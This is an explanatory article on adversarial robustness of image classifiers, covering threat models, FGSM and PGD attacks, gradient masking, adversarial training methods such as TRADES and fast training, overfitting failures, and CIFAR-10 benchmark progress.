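# Adversarial training, ensembles and dropout as defences, and how to measure adversarial robustness

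## Adversarial examples, threat models and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the usual illustration, a photograph of a panda. After a pattern too faint for any viewer to notice is added to the photograph, an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes) labels it "gibbon".

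In the early 2000s, spammers were beating simple spam filters by padding their messages with innocent words. About a decade later, Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep neural networks. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) summarises their finding that adversarial images lie close to images the network classifies correctly, but random sampling nearby rarely hits one, so the attacker has to search for them. Many also transfer, which means that an example made against one network often fools another with a different design or different training data.

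Many of the defences researchers have tried are versions of three ideas. Adversarial training trains the model on inputs altered to fool it. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models. Other defences add randomness, for instance through dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. To judge any of these defences, we need to know how often the defended model is still right under attack, which depends on what the attacker can do.

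### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence, because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses the same three headings in its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

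Let C(x) be the class that the model assigns to input x, y the correct class and x′ the altered input. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong answer, C(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attacker wants a particular wrong answer y*, so that C(x′) = y*. For example, someone spreading malware wants the model to classify it as harmless. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines both goals this way. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so robustness to untargeted attacks is the stronger claim for a defender, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

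Threat models differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows its architecture, its weights and the full design of the defence. If the defence draws random numbers when it classifies an input, this attacker knows their distribution but not the draw. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the model's replies. If the replies include scores, such as a probability for each class, the attacker can change one input value slightly, see whether the probability of the right class falls, and use this to estimate which way to change the input to cause an error. If the replies contain only the final label, most small changes have no visible effect, so the attacker needs many more queries.

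An attacker who sees only a model's predicted labels can still fool it. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) tested this on handwritten-digit classifiers trained on commercial services from Amazon and Google. The attackers had no access to the models' weights and discarded everything in the replies except the top label. They used 800 queries per service to train a small substitute model that imitated each classifier. They then made adversarial examples against the substitute, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, and sent them to the services. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96% of them and Google's 89%, though the allowed changes were large and these were simple 2016 models.

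Researchers mostly evaluate defences in the white-box setting, partly because of Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that one should assume the enemy knows the design and keep secret only what is easy to replace, such as a key. Also, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so robustness to the former implies robustness to the latter, but not the reverse. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly argues that white-box access permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence.

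### Budgets, norms and the CIFAR-10 images

An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a real gibbon. The threat model therefore includes a perturbation budget, ε, which caps the size of the change δ = x′ − x. Measuring size requires a norm, and two norms dominate work on images:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single input value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed inputs, so an attacker limited by it can change one value more by changing the others less.

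The standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 10,000 reserved for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The files store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1.

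The most common ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker move every colour value of every pixel up or down by as much as 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can end anywhere between 112 and 128. Papers write this budget as 8, 8/255 or 0.031. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker could change only one colour value, by half its range, or change all 3,072 values by about 2.3 steps each.

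A small norm is an imperfect proxy for a change that leaves the correct answer the same. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated from a small study with human viewers that roughly 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 no longer fit their original label, so some of the errors counted on this benchmark are not real errors. In other fields, the size of the change hardly matters. An altered malicious program, for example, only has to keep working. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails even under these budgets will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

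### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier is simple enough that we can work out by hand how a 3% change can overturn its answer. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 values of an image x by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. If w is the list of weights, the score is w·x, and adding a change δ to the image makes it w·x + w·δ.

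To push a cat towards "dog", the attacker lowers every value with a positive weight by ε and raises every value with a negative weight by ε. In symbols, δ = −ε · sign(w). Each value then contributes a shift of only 0.01 × 8/255, about 0.0003. But all the shifts point the same way, and there are 3,072 of them:

ε‖w‖₁ = ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = (8/255) × 30.72 ≈ 0.96

No change within the budget can move the score further. The classifier now labels a cat image as a dog, even though its original score of 0.9 may look like a comfortable margin.

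Now let the same 3,072 values move by the same amount, with a coin toss deciding each direction. Most of the shifts cancel. The typical change in the score is one standard deviation:

ε‖w‖₂ = (8/255) × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017

The deliberate change is about 55 times as large as the random one, although no single value moved further. It would take a random fluctuation of nearly 29 standard deviations to overturn even a score of 0.5. A model can therefore withstand noise and still fail under attack. The gap also widens as the input grows, because doubling the number of values doubles the worst-case shift but increases the random shift by a factor of only √2.

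This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score can move by εmn, which grows with n while ε stays fixed. When the paper tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a change of 2|w·x|/‖w‖₁ per value exactly reverses a linear score. For a score of 0.4 in the example above, that is between 6 and 7 of the 255 steps.

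Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. Many deep networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the pieces along straight lines leading away from an image and found significantly more bends in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The original image and its adversarial version did not lie on the same piece. The argument that many small changes add up to a large one holds for linear models, but it is at best an incomplete explanation of deep networks.

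### FGSM and PGD

A deep network has no single list of weights to read the signs from, but it has a gradient. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the output of the model with weights θ moves away from the right label y. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each input value, how steeply the loss rises when that value increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues treats this list as the weights of a linear model and takes one full-sized step:

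x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

If increasing the red value of 120 from the earlier example raises the loss, FGSM sets it to 128. On a linear model, such as the one for 3s and 7s, this is the worst possible change within the budget. On a nonlinear network, the slope may change partway through the step, so FGSM may not find the worst change.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and measuring the slope again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. With step size α, one step is

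xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where Π, the projection, moves any point that has left the budget back to the nearest point inside it. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget.

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, suppose the random start moves the earlier red value of 120 to 125. The gradient there is positive, so the first step raises the value to 127. The gradient is still positive, and the second step would raise it to 129, but that is 9 above the original, so the projection sets it back to 128. By now the other 3,071 values have also moved, and the gradient for this one may have changed sign, in which case the third step lowers it to 126. The projection also keeps values within the valid colour range, so a value of 252 can rise only to 255. Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation instead of clipping each value.

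Mądry and colleagues also used PGD to generate the images for adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on the worst inputs the attack can find.

### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. No one can try every change, because even if only whole steps are allowed, each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 permitted settings. In practice, researchers measure the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack.

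Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check, whereas a failed attack shows only that this search, with these settings, found nothing. A better search may find adversarial examples for images previously counted as robust, but it cannot invalidate those already found, so the measured figure for a given model and budget can only fall as attacks improve. Athalye and colleagues describe the same asymmetry, in which an attacker needs one method that works while a defender has to show that no method does.

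The table shows how much the measured robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues depends on the attack. Every row uses the same model, with the same weights and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| 7-step PGD against an ordinarily trained copy, then transferred | 86.0% |
| 7-step PGD against a second, independently trained robust copy, then transferred | 64.2% |
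| White-box FGSM | 56.1% |
| White-box PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

An evaluator who tried only the weakest transfer attack could have reported that the classifier was nearly invulnerable. Stopping at FGSM would have overstated its robust accuracy by about 10 percentage points compared with 20 steps of PGD, or around a thousand images on the full test set.

Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think that 45.8% was close to the true robust accuracy. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a handful of images, and it reached very similar losses each time. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but allowed that there might be isolated inputs with much higher loss that PGD does not find. Because attacks fail on different images, evaluators now usually run several and count an image as robust only if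 all of them fail. AutoAttack, the standard suite of four attacks, works this way. Only a mathematical proof or a statistical guarantee can bound robust accuracy from below.

### Gradient masking

The bound can also be very loose. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient, which a defence may degrade without removing any adversarial examples (gradient masking).

A staircase function is a simple example of this effect. Suppose a model takes one number x between 0 and 1, rounds it down to the nearest tenth, and answers "yes" if the result is at least 0.5. At x = 0.49, the rounded value is 0.4 and the answer is "no". The function is flat there, so its gradient is zero, and both attacks leave x unchanged because they add a multiple of the gradient's sign. But increasing x by 0.01, well within a budget of 8/255, changes the answer to "yes".

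PGD's random start might land on the next stair by luck when there is a single input, but it hardly ever will with 3,072. If the cat-or-dog classifier from above rounds its score down to the nearest tenth before the loss is computed, an image with a score of 0.45 sits in the middle of a stair. A random start shifts the score by about 0.01, which is too little to leave the stair, and the gradient there is zero, so PGD doesn't move any further. The evaluator records the image as robust, but the change −ε · sign(w) still takes the underlying score to −0.51 and the answer to "dog", exactly as before. The rounding only removed the gradient that PGD needs to find this change, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient of the unrounded score instead.

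Athalye and colleagues call gradients "shattered" when a defence, by design or through numerical problems, leaves them missing or wrong. A likely example from the 2016 experiments with substitute models is a network trained partly on adversarial examples with perturbations of size 0.15. Direct attacks on it at ε = 0.3 succeeded 10% of the time, while examples made against a substitute, which had learned only from the network's labels, succeeded 39% of the time. An attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it, so the direct attack must have missed some adversarial examples. Doubling the size of the training perturbations reduced both success rates at ε = 0.3 to about 1%.

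A black-box attack beating a white-box one is a warning sign of gradient masking, and so is FGSM beating PGD. Evaluators now use a short list of such signs to test for masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these signs do not cover every case, so a defence can pass the test even when its robustness comes from masked gradients.

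## How to train a model on its own adversarial examples

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training instead minimises the average loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within the budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

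The inner maximisation finds the change δ that raises the loss on image x the most, with the weights θ held fixed. This is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer part finds weights that keep this worst loss small on average (E) over all images x and their labels y. If the worst loss on an image is small enough, no change within the budget fools the model on that image, but PGD can't prove this because it may miss the worst change.

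The training loop alternates between the two parts:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack each image with PGD from a random start, using the model's current weights. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images, with their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower that loss.
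4. Throw the attacked images away and draw the next batch.

Step 3 holds the attacked images fixed, although the worst change to an image depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies holding them fixed. At the worst point, a slight shift in δ barely changes the loss, so the slope of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary slope at that point. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neural networks trained with PGD meet neither condition. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

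### Why the attack has to run inside the loop

Attacking the training images once and training on stored copies takes much less computation, but the model could learn to resist only those particular perturbations and remain as vulnerable as before to new ones. Consider the cat-or-dog classifier from the previous section, whose score an attacker could shift by 0.96. Suppose training on the stored images flips the sign of half its weights. Half of each stored perturbation now pushes the score up and half pushes it down, so the two effects cancel. But an attacker who reads the new weights can make new perturbations that still shift the score by 0.96.

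Deep networks behave similarly. In the previous section's table, PGD examples made against an ordinarily trained network barely affected the robust model, while PGD examples made against the robust model's own weights did far more damage. A stored set of adversarial examples made against an ordinary network would therefore probably become easy for the model long before it became robust.

The attack used in training must also be strong enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large budgets, their networks overfitted to the one-step examples and had no robustness to PGD. At small budgets the loss is often close to linear across the permitted range, so FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD and works as a training attack. The network must be large enough too. Small networks that could learn to classify digits with ordinary training gave the same answer for every image when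 trained against PGD.

### A more recent recipe

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues kept the loop but changed much of the setup around it. They took most of their settings from an earlier method near the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

| Choice | Setting | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 10 PGD steps of 2/255, ε = 8/255 | Finds the training examples |
| Loss | TRADES, β = 5 | Balances clean accuracy against stability under attack |
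| Weight averaging | Decay rate 0.995 | Evens out the jumps between single updates |
| Label smoothing | 0.1 | Discourages extreme confidence |
| Training images | 1 real for every 7 synthetic | Gives the model far more to learn from |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | Keeps the weights small |
| Learning rate | Peak of 0.1 to 0.3, lower for larger datasets | Sets the size of each update; it follows a cycle over the run |
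| Batch size | 1,024 or 2,048 | Sets how many images each update averages over |

Ten steps of 2/255 can move a colour value by up to 20/255. The permitted range is 16/255 wide, so the attack can reach either end of it from any random start. The seven steps of the 2017 procedure could move a value by at most 14/255.

For weight averaging, the training program keeps a second copy of the weights and moves it slightly towards each new set. With a decay rate of 0.995, each new set contributes 0.5% to the average, which reflects roughly the last 200 sets. The developer uses the averaged copy as the finished model. Label smoothing takes 0.1 of the target probability away from the correct class and spreads it over all ten classes, so the model gains nothing by pushing its confidence towards 100%.

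The synthetic images come from diffusion models, which are image generators, trained here to produce pictures like those in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so a long run on these alone would repeat each one thousands of times. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 500 million samples, and most of the synthetic images appeared only once or twice. The model reached 73.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% clean accuracy. Another of their models, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7% under AutoAttack, so real images are not essential if the generator is good.

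### The two terms of TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the observation that a model can fail under attack for two reasons. It may misclassify the image even before the attack, or it may classify it correctly but so close to the border between two classes that a change within the budget carries the image across. They called the first share natural error and the second boundary error:

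robust error = natural error + boundary error

The 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues had a robust error of 54.2% under 20-step PGD, made up of 12.7% natural error and 41.5% boundary error.

TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues built on this split, has one term for each kind of error. If p(x) is the model's list of class probabilities for image x, the loss is

−log p(x)ᵧ + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

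The first term is the usual loss on the unaltered image, and it is small when the correct class y gets a high probability. The second measures how far an attacker can move the model's output away from its output on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two lists of probabilities:

KL( p ‖ q ) = Σ pₖ · log(pₖ / qₖ)

The KL divergence is zero if the two lists are identical. Zhang and colleagues wrote the second term with a general loss and the weight as 1/λ. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the version with KL and β but puts the lists in the opposite order, which Zhang and colleagues also allow.

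If a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked image, the first term of the loss is −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11. The divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23, and multiplying it by β = 5 gives a second term of 1.13. The model classifies both images correctly, but more than nine-tenths of the loss comes from the difference between its two predictions. If it instead gave each class a probability of 0.5 on both images, the second term would be zero and only the first would push it towards the correct class.

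The second term does not contain the label, so a developer can compute it on unlabelled images. It also changes the attack inside the loop, which now searches for the image whose output differs most from the clean output, regardless of the correct answer. This attack can't start from the clean image, because the divergence there is at its minimum of zero and the gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a tiny amount of random noise first, which gives PGD a nonzero gradient to follow.

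A larger β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. On a small CIFAR-10 network, raising β from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.7% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7%.

### Where the ninefold cost comes from

Bartoldson and colleagues counted the arithmetic in one update of their recipe, using a forward pass (running the model once on a batch) as the unit. The backward pass that computes the gradient costs about two units in ordinary training, so an ordinary update costs three. Their adversarial update costs 27:

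| Part of the update | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Output on the clean images, for the attack to compare against | 1 |
| 10 attack steps, at 2 each | 20 |
| Outputs on the clean and attacked images, for the TRADES loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both sets of images | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

An attack step takes two units of computation rather than three because it needs the gradient only for the image, not for the weights. The final backward pass takes twice the usual computation because the loss involves two versions of every image. Reusing the clean output could save one unit, but the attack would still account for most of the computation.

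*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar increase in measured running time. Ordinary training of a CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes, and training with 7-step PGD took 5,418, about seven times as long.

### Free and fast adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues avoided running a separate attack. Their "free" method computes the gradients for the weights and the image in a single backward pass, then uses the first to update the model and the second to take a full-sized FGSM step on the perturbation. One step makes a weak attack, so the method trains on each batch m times in a row, improving the perturbation each time. It divides the number of passes through the dataset by m to keep the total number of updates the same. Each new batch starts from the previous batch's final perturbation.

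With m = 8, training took 785 minutes. The model's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts was 46.3%, slightly above the 45.5% of the model trained with 7-step PGD, but its clean accuracy was about a point lower than that model's. At m = 2, clean accuracy was 91.5% but robust accuracy was only 33.4%. At m = 10, clean accuracy had fallen to 83.9% and robustness had stopped improving. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the method needed four graphics processors and about two days, whereas earlier groups had used 53 and 128 processors.

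In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) went back to a single FGSM step but started it from a random point within the budget. Each update then needs one backward pass for the attack and one for the weights, about twice the work of ordinary training. They also borrowed speed-ups from ordinary training, using lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run. Their method, "fast" adversarial training, produced a CIFAR-10 model with 45% robust accuracy in six minutes on one graphics processor. The older PGD code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware.

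Most of that saving came from the speed-ups rather than the weaker attack. With the same speed-ups, PGD training and free training each reached 45% in about 17 minutes. The next table shows longer runs by Wong and colleagues, all with the speed-ups and at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy is the accuracy against a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
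|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

In Wong and colleagues' results, the one-step method takes less than a fifth as long as PGD training but gives robust accuracy between four and five percentage points lower, although they describe it as just as effective. The robustness it does provide appears to be real. On two small networks for handwritten digits, an exact verification method proved that 96.8% of test images were safe at ε = 0.1 after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. Gradient masking cannot inflate these figures, because the verification method does not rely on gradients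 to find failures.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Two of the one-step runs in the table ended with no robustness. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. During training, the model's accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. Its accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, stays high, so a developer who monitors only the loss on that attack won't notice the failure.

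The red value of 120 from the previous section helps explain the failure. Without a random start, FGSM moves it to 112 or 128, never to a value in between. The model can learn to answer correctly when every value is at the edge of its range, while still failing at 124. PGD moves in steps of 2, so it can reach 124 and find the error. A step of 16/255 has the same effect as FGSM without a random start, even when the start is random, because even a value that starts at 112 lands on 128. Wong and colleagues concluded that training examples have to cover the whole permitted range.

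*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes this explanation. A version of PGD training modified to test whether variety matters reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for standard PGD training and 0% for FGSM training. The paper argues that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, and FGSM's linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances. If the gradient's signs do not depend on the starting point, the typical ℓ2 length of the perturbation after a random start is about 18% below the maximum with a step of 8/255, 11% below with a step of 10/255, and equal to the maximum with a step of 16/255. Wong and colleagues' results fit both explanations, but the experiment with modified PGD is evidence against theirs.

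A random start does not remove the problem in either case. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* found that it fails at larger budgets. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reported the collapse after about 15,000 batches and suggested that the random start mainly helps the model recover from brief failures. It tested this by removing the random start and running a few batches of PGD training whenever robustness collapsed. The model failed and recovered several times and ended up robust.

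The simplest safeguard is to run PGD on a small batch of training images at regular intervals and stop when accuracy drops sharply. This only partly saved the two failed runs of Wong and colleagues, which reached robust accuracies of 38.9% and 40.4%, with clean accuracy down to about 71%. Switching briefly to PGD, as in the recovery experiment, lets training continue. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) surveys several other remedies that change the attack or the loss. N-FGSM uses stronger perturbations and omits the projection that would bring them back within the budget. GradAlign penalises differences between the gradients at the clean and attacked images, which keeps the loss close to linear between them. Other methods learn a good starting point or reuse perturbations from earlier passes through the data.

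*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025), a doctoral thesis that draws here on papers from 2023 and 2024, traces the collapse to "abnormal" adversarial examples, which the attack step produces but which fail to mislead the model. Training on them bends the border between classes further, which produces more of them. At a budget of 16/255, a standard one-step method collapsed in the ninth pass through the data, and suppressing the abnormal examples prevented the collapse. Lin also describes the collapsed network as relying on a shortcut that defeats the one-step attack without making the network robust, and disrupts this shortcut by perturbing the weights during training. A developer could track the number of abnormal examples as an early warning, since the training attack produces them anyway.

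### Robust overfitting

Training with full PGD avoids the sudden collapse, but robust accuracy can still decline gradually if training runs too long. In ordinary deep learning, longer training rarely harms accuracy on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it does considerable harm in adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 procedure of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on the test set throughout. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at pass 100, then declined to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

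They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Robust overfitting shows up as a gap in robust accuracy between training and test images, whereas catastrophic overfitting also shows up on the training images. Robust overfitting also affects one-step training and TRADES. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

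Early stopping explains most of the nearly ten-point gain that TRADES appeared to get from a better loss. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% accuracy for TRADES and 47.0% for the model of Mądry and colleagues under the same 20-step attack, but they had saved the TRADES model near its peak. When Rice and colleagues also chose the best saved model, plain PGD training reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack.

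Choosing when to stop training by looking at test results gives an optimistic figure, so Rice and colleagues also set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them during training and kept the version of the model that did best on them. A smaller network chosen this way reached 53.1% on the test set, close to the 53.3% it reached at its best. Early stopping beat the usual remedies for overfitting, which they tested by training the same network to the end. Covering a random square of each training image gave 51.2%, blending pairs of images gave 50.9%, and penalising large weights gave 47.0% at best. Cutting the learning rate more gradually only smoothed the decline and lowered the peak. Larger networks had higher peaks but declined too.

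Extra data was the only addition that clearly helped. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which raised robust accuracy to 59.8% when combined with early stopping. Without early stopping, robust accuracy varied widely from one pass over the training data to the next and averaged 52.9%. Bartoldson and colleagues took the same idea much further with synthetic images. A model that rarely sees the same image twice has little opportunity to memorise it.

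Adversarial weight perturbation applies the idea of an attack to the weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) starts from the loss on attacked images, ρ(w), and asks that it stay low even if someone moves the weights slightly in the worst direction:

min over w of max over v of ρ(w + v), with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖wₗ‖ for every layer l

The training program first attacks the images as usual. It then adds a small change v to the weights w to raise the loss, computes the gradient there, subtracts v and applies the update to the original weights. In each layer, the norm of v is limited to a fraction γ of the norm of the weights, because layers differ in scale. If γ were 0.01, a layer whose weights had a norm of 20 could move by at most 0.2. If ρ(w) is the loss on the attacked images, ρ(w + v) equals ρ(w) plus the increase that v causes, so the method minimises both the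 loss and its steepness around the current weights.

The case for a flat loss is mainly empirical. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that many successful remedies for robust overfitting end up in flatter regions, and that several studies link flatness to a smaller gap between training and test robustness. To measure flatness, the paper moves the weights in a random direction, runs a new 10-step PGD attack on the test images and records how much the loss rises. Its own remedy, which replaces the fixed labels with softer ones, also gave a flatter loss. But these comparisons cannot rule out that a flat loss accompanies good robustness without causing it.

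Rice and colleagues treated robust and catastrophic overfitting as separate problems. Lin argues that in both, as in ordinary overfitting, the network memorises particular training patterns too strongly, and proposes a single framework for reducing this. Even if the cause is shared, a developer still needs to run PGD during training on a batch of training images to catch the sudden collapse of catastrophic overfitting, and on held-out images to catch the slow decline of robust overfitting.

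## What adversarial training gains and what it costs

Between 2017 and 2024, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 rose from 44.04% to 73.71%. Both figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack and also records any lower result from a stronger attack. The model at 44.04% is that of Mądry and colleagues. The model at 73.71% is the one that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024, and it still held first place in April 2026. These were the main steps between them:

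| Year | What was new | Network | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled images | WideResNet-28-10 | Real | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | Data augmentation | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 92.2% | 66.6% |
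| 2023 | Better image generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | More computation, better divided between size and data | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |

WideResNets are a common family of image networks, and the two numbers give a network's depth and width.

### Where the gains came from

The records mix changes in the training method, the data and the size of the network. Some leaderboard entries differ mainly in one of these, which gives a rough idea of what each contributed:

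| What changed | What stayed the same | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training method, 2017 to 2022 | WideResNet-34-10, no added images | 44.0% → 58.0% |
| Real images added | WideResNet-70-16, same 2020 paper | 57.1% → 65.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10 → 70-16 | 100 million synthetic images, same 2021 paper | 63.4% → 66.1% |
| WideResNet-34-20 → 70-16 | No added images, same 2020 paper | 56.8% → 57.1% |

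Better methods added 14 points, though part of this probably came from early stopping rather than new loss functions. Adding real images gained almost nine points and raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1%. A larger network added nearly three points when data was plentiful but hardly any when it was not, so the separate gains cannot be added up.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found the same interaction in a more controlled experiment. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 models with different losses, model sizes, numbers of attack steps and data, then fitted a statistical model to predict robust accuracy from these choices. The most useful predictors were synthetic data, the loss and model size. Results depended heavily on the loss and on weight averaging when there was no synthetic data, but adding it made those choices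 matter less and model size matter more.

Earlier record holders had also made their networks too large for the amount of data they used. With the same computation as the 2023 record, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network (79 million weights, down from 267 million) on more images and raised the score from 70.7% to 71.6%.

Wu, Song and colleagues have since claimed a higher score in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper. They report 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy with a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to each other. This design depends heavily on synthetic data. In shorter runs with a smaller version, robust accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9% with only CIFAR-10 training images and 73.8% when nine in ten training images were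 synthetic.

The result is plausible, but it comes from the team's own test. RobustBench did not list the model in April 2026, and the paper compares it with the 71.07% record of 2023 rather than with 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published in June, still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first.

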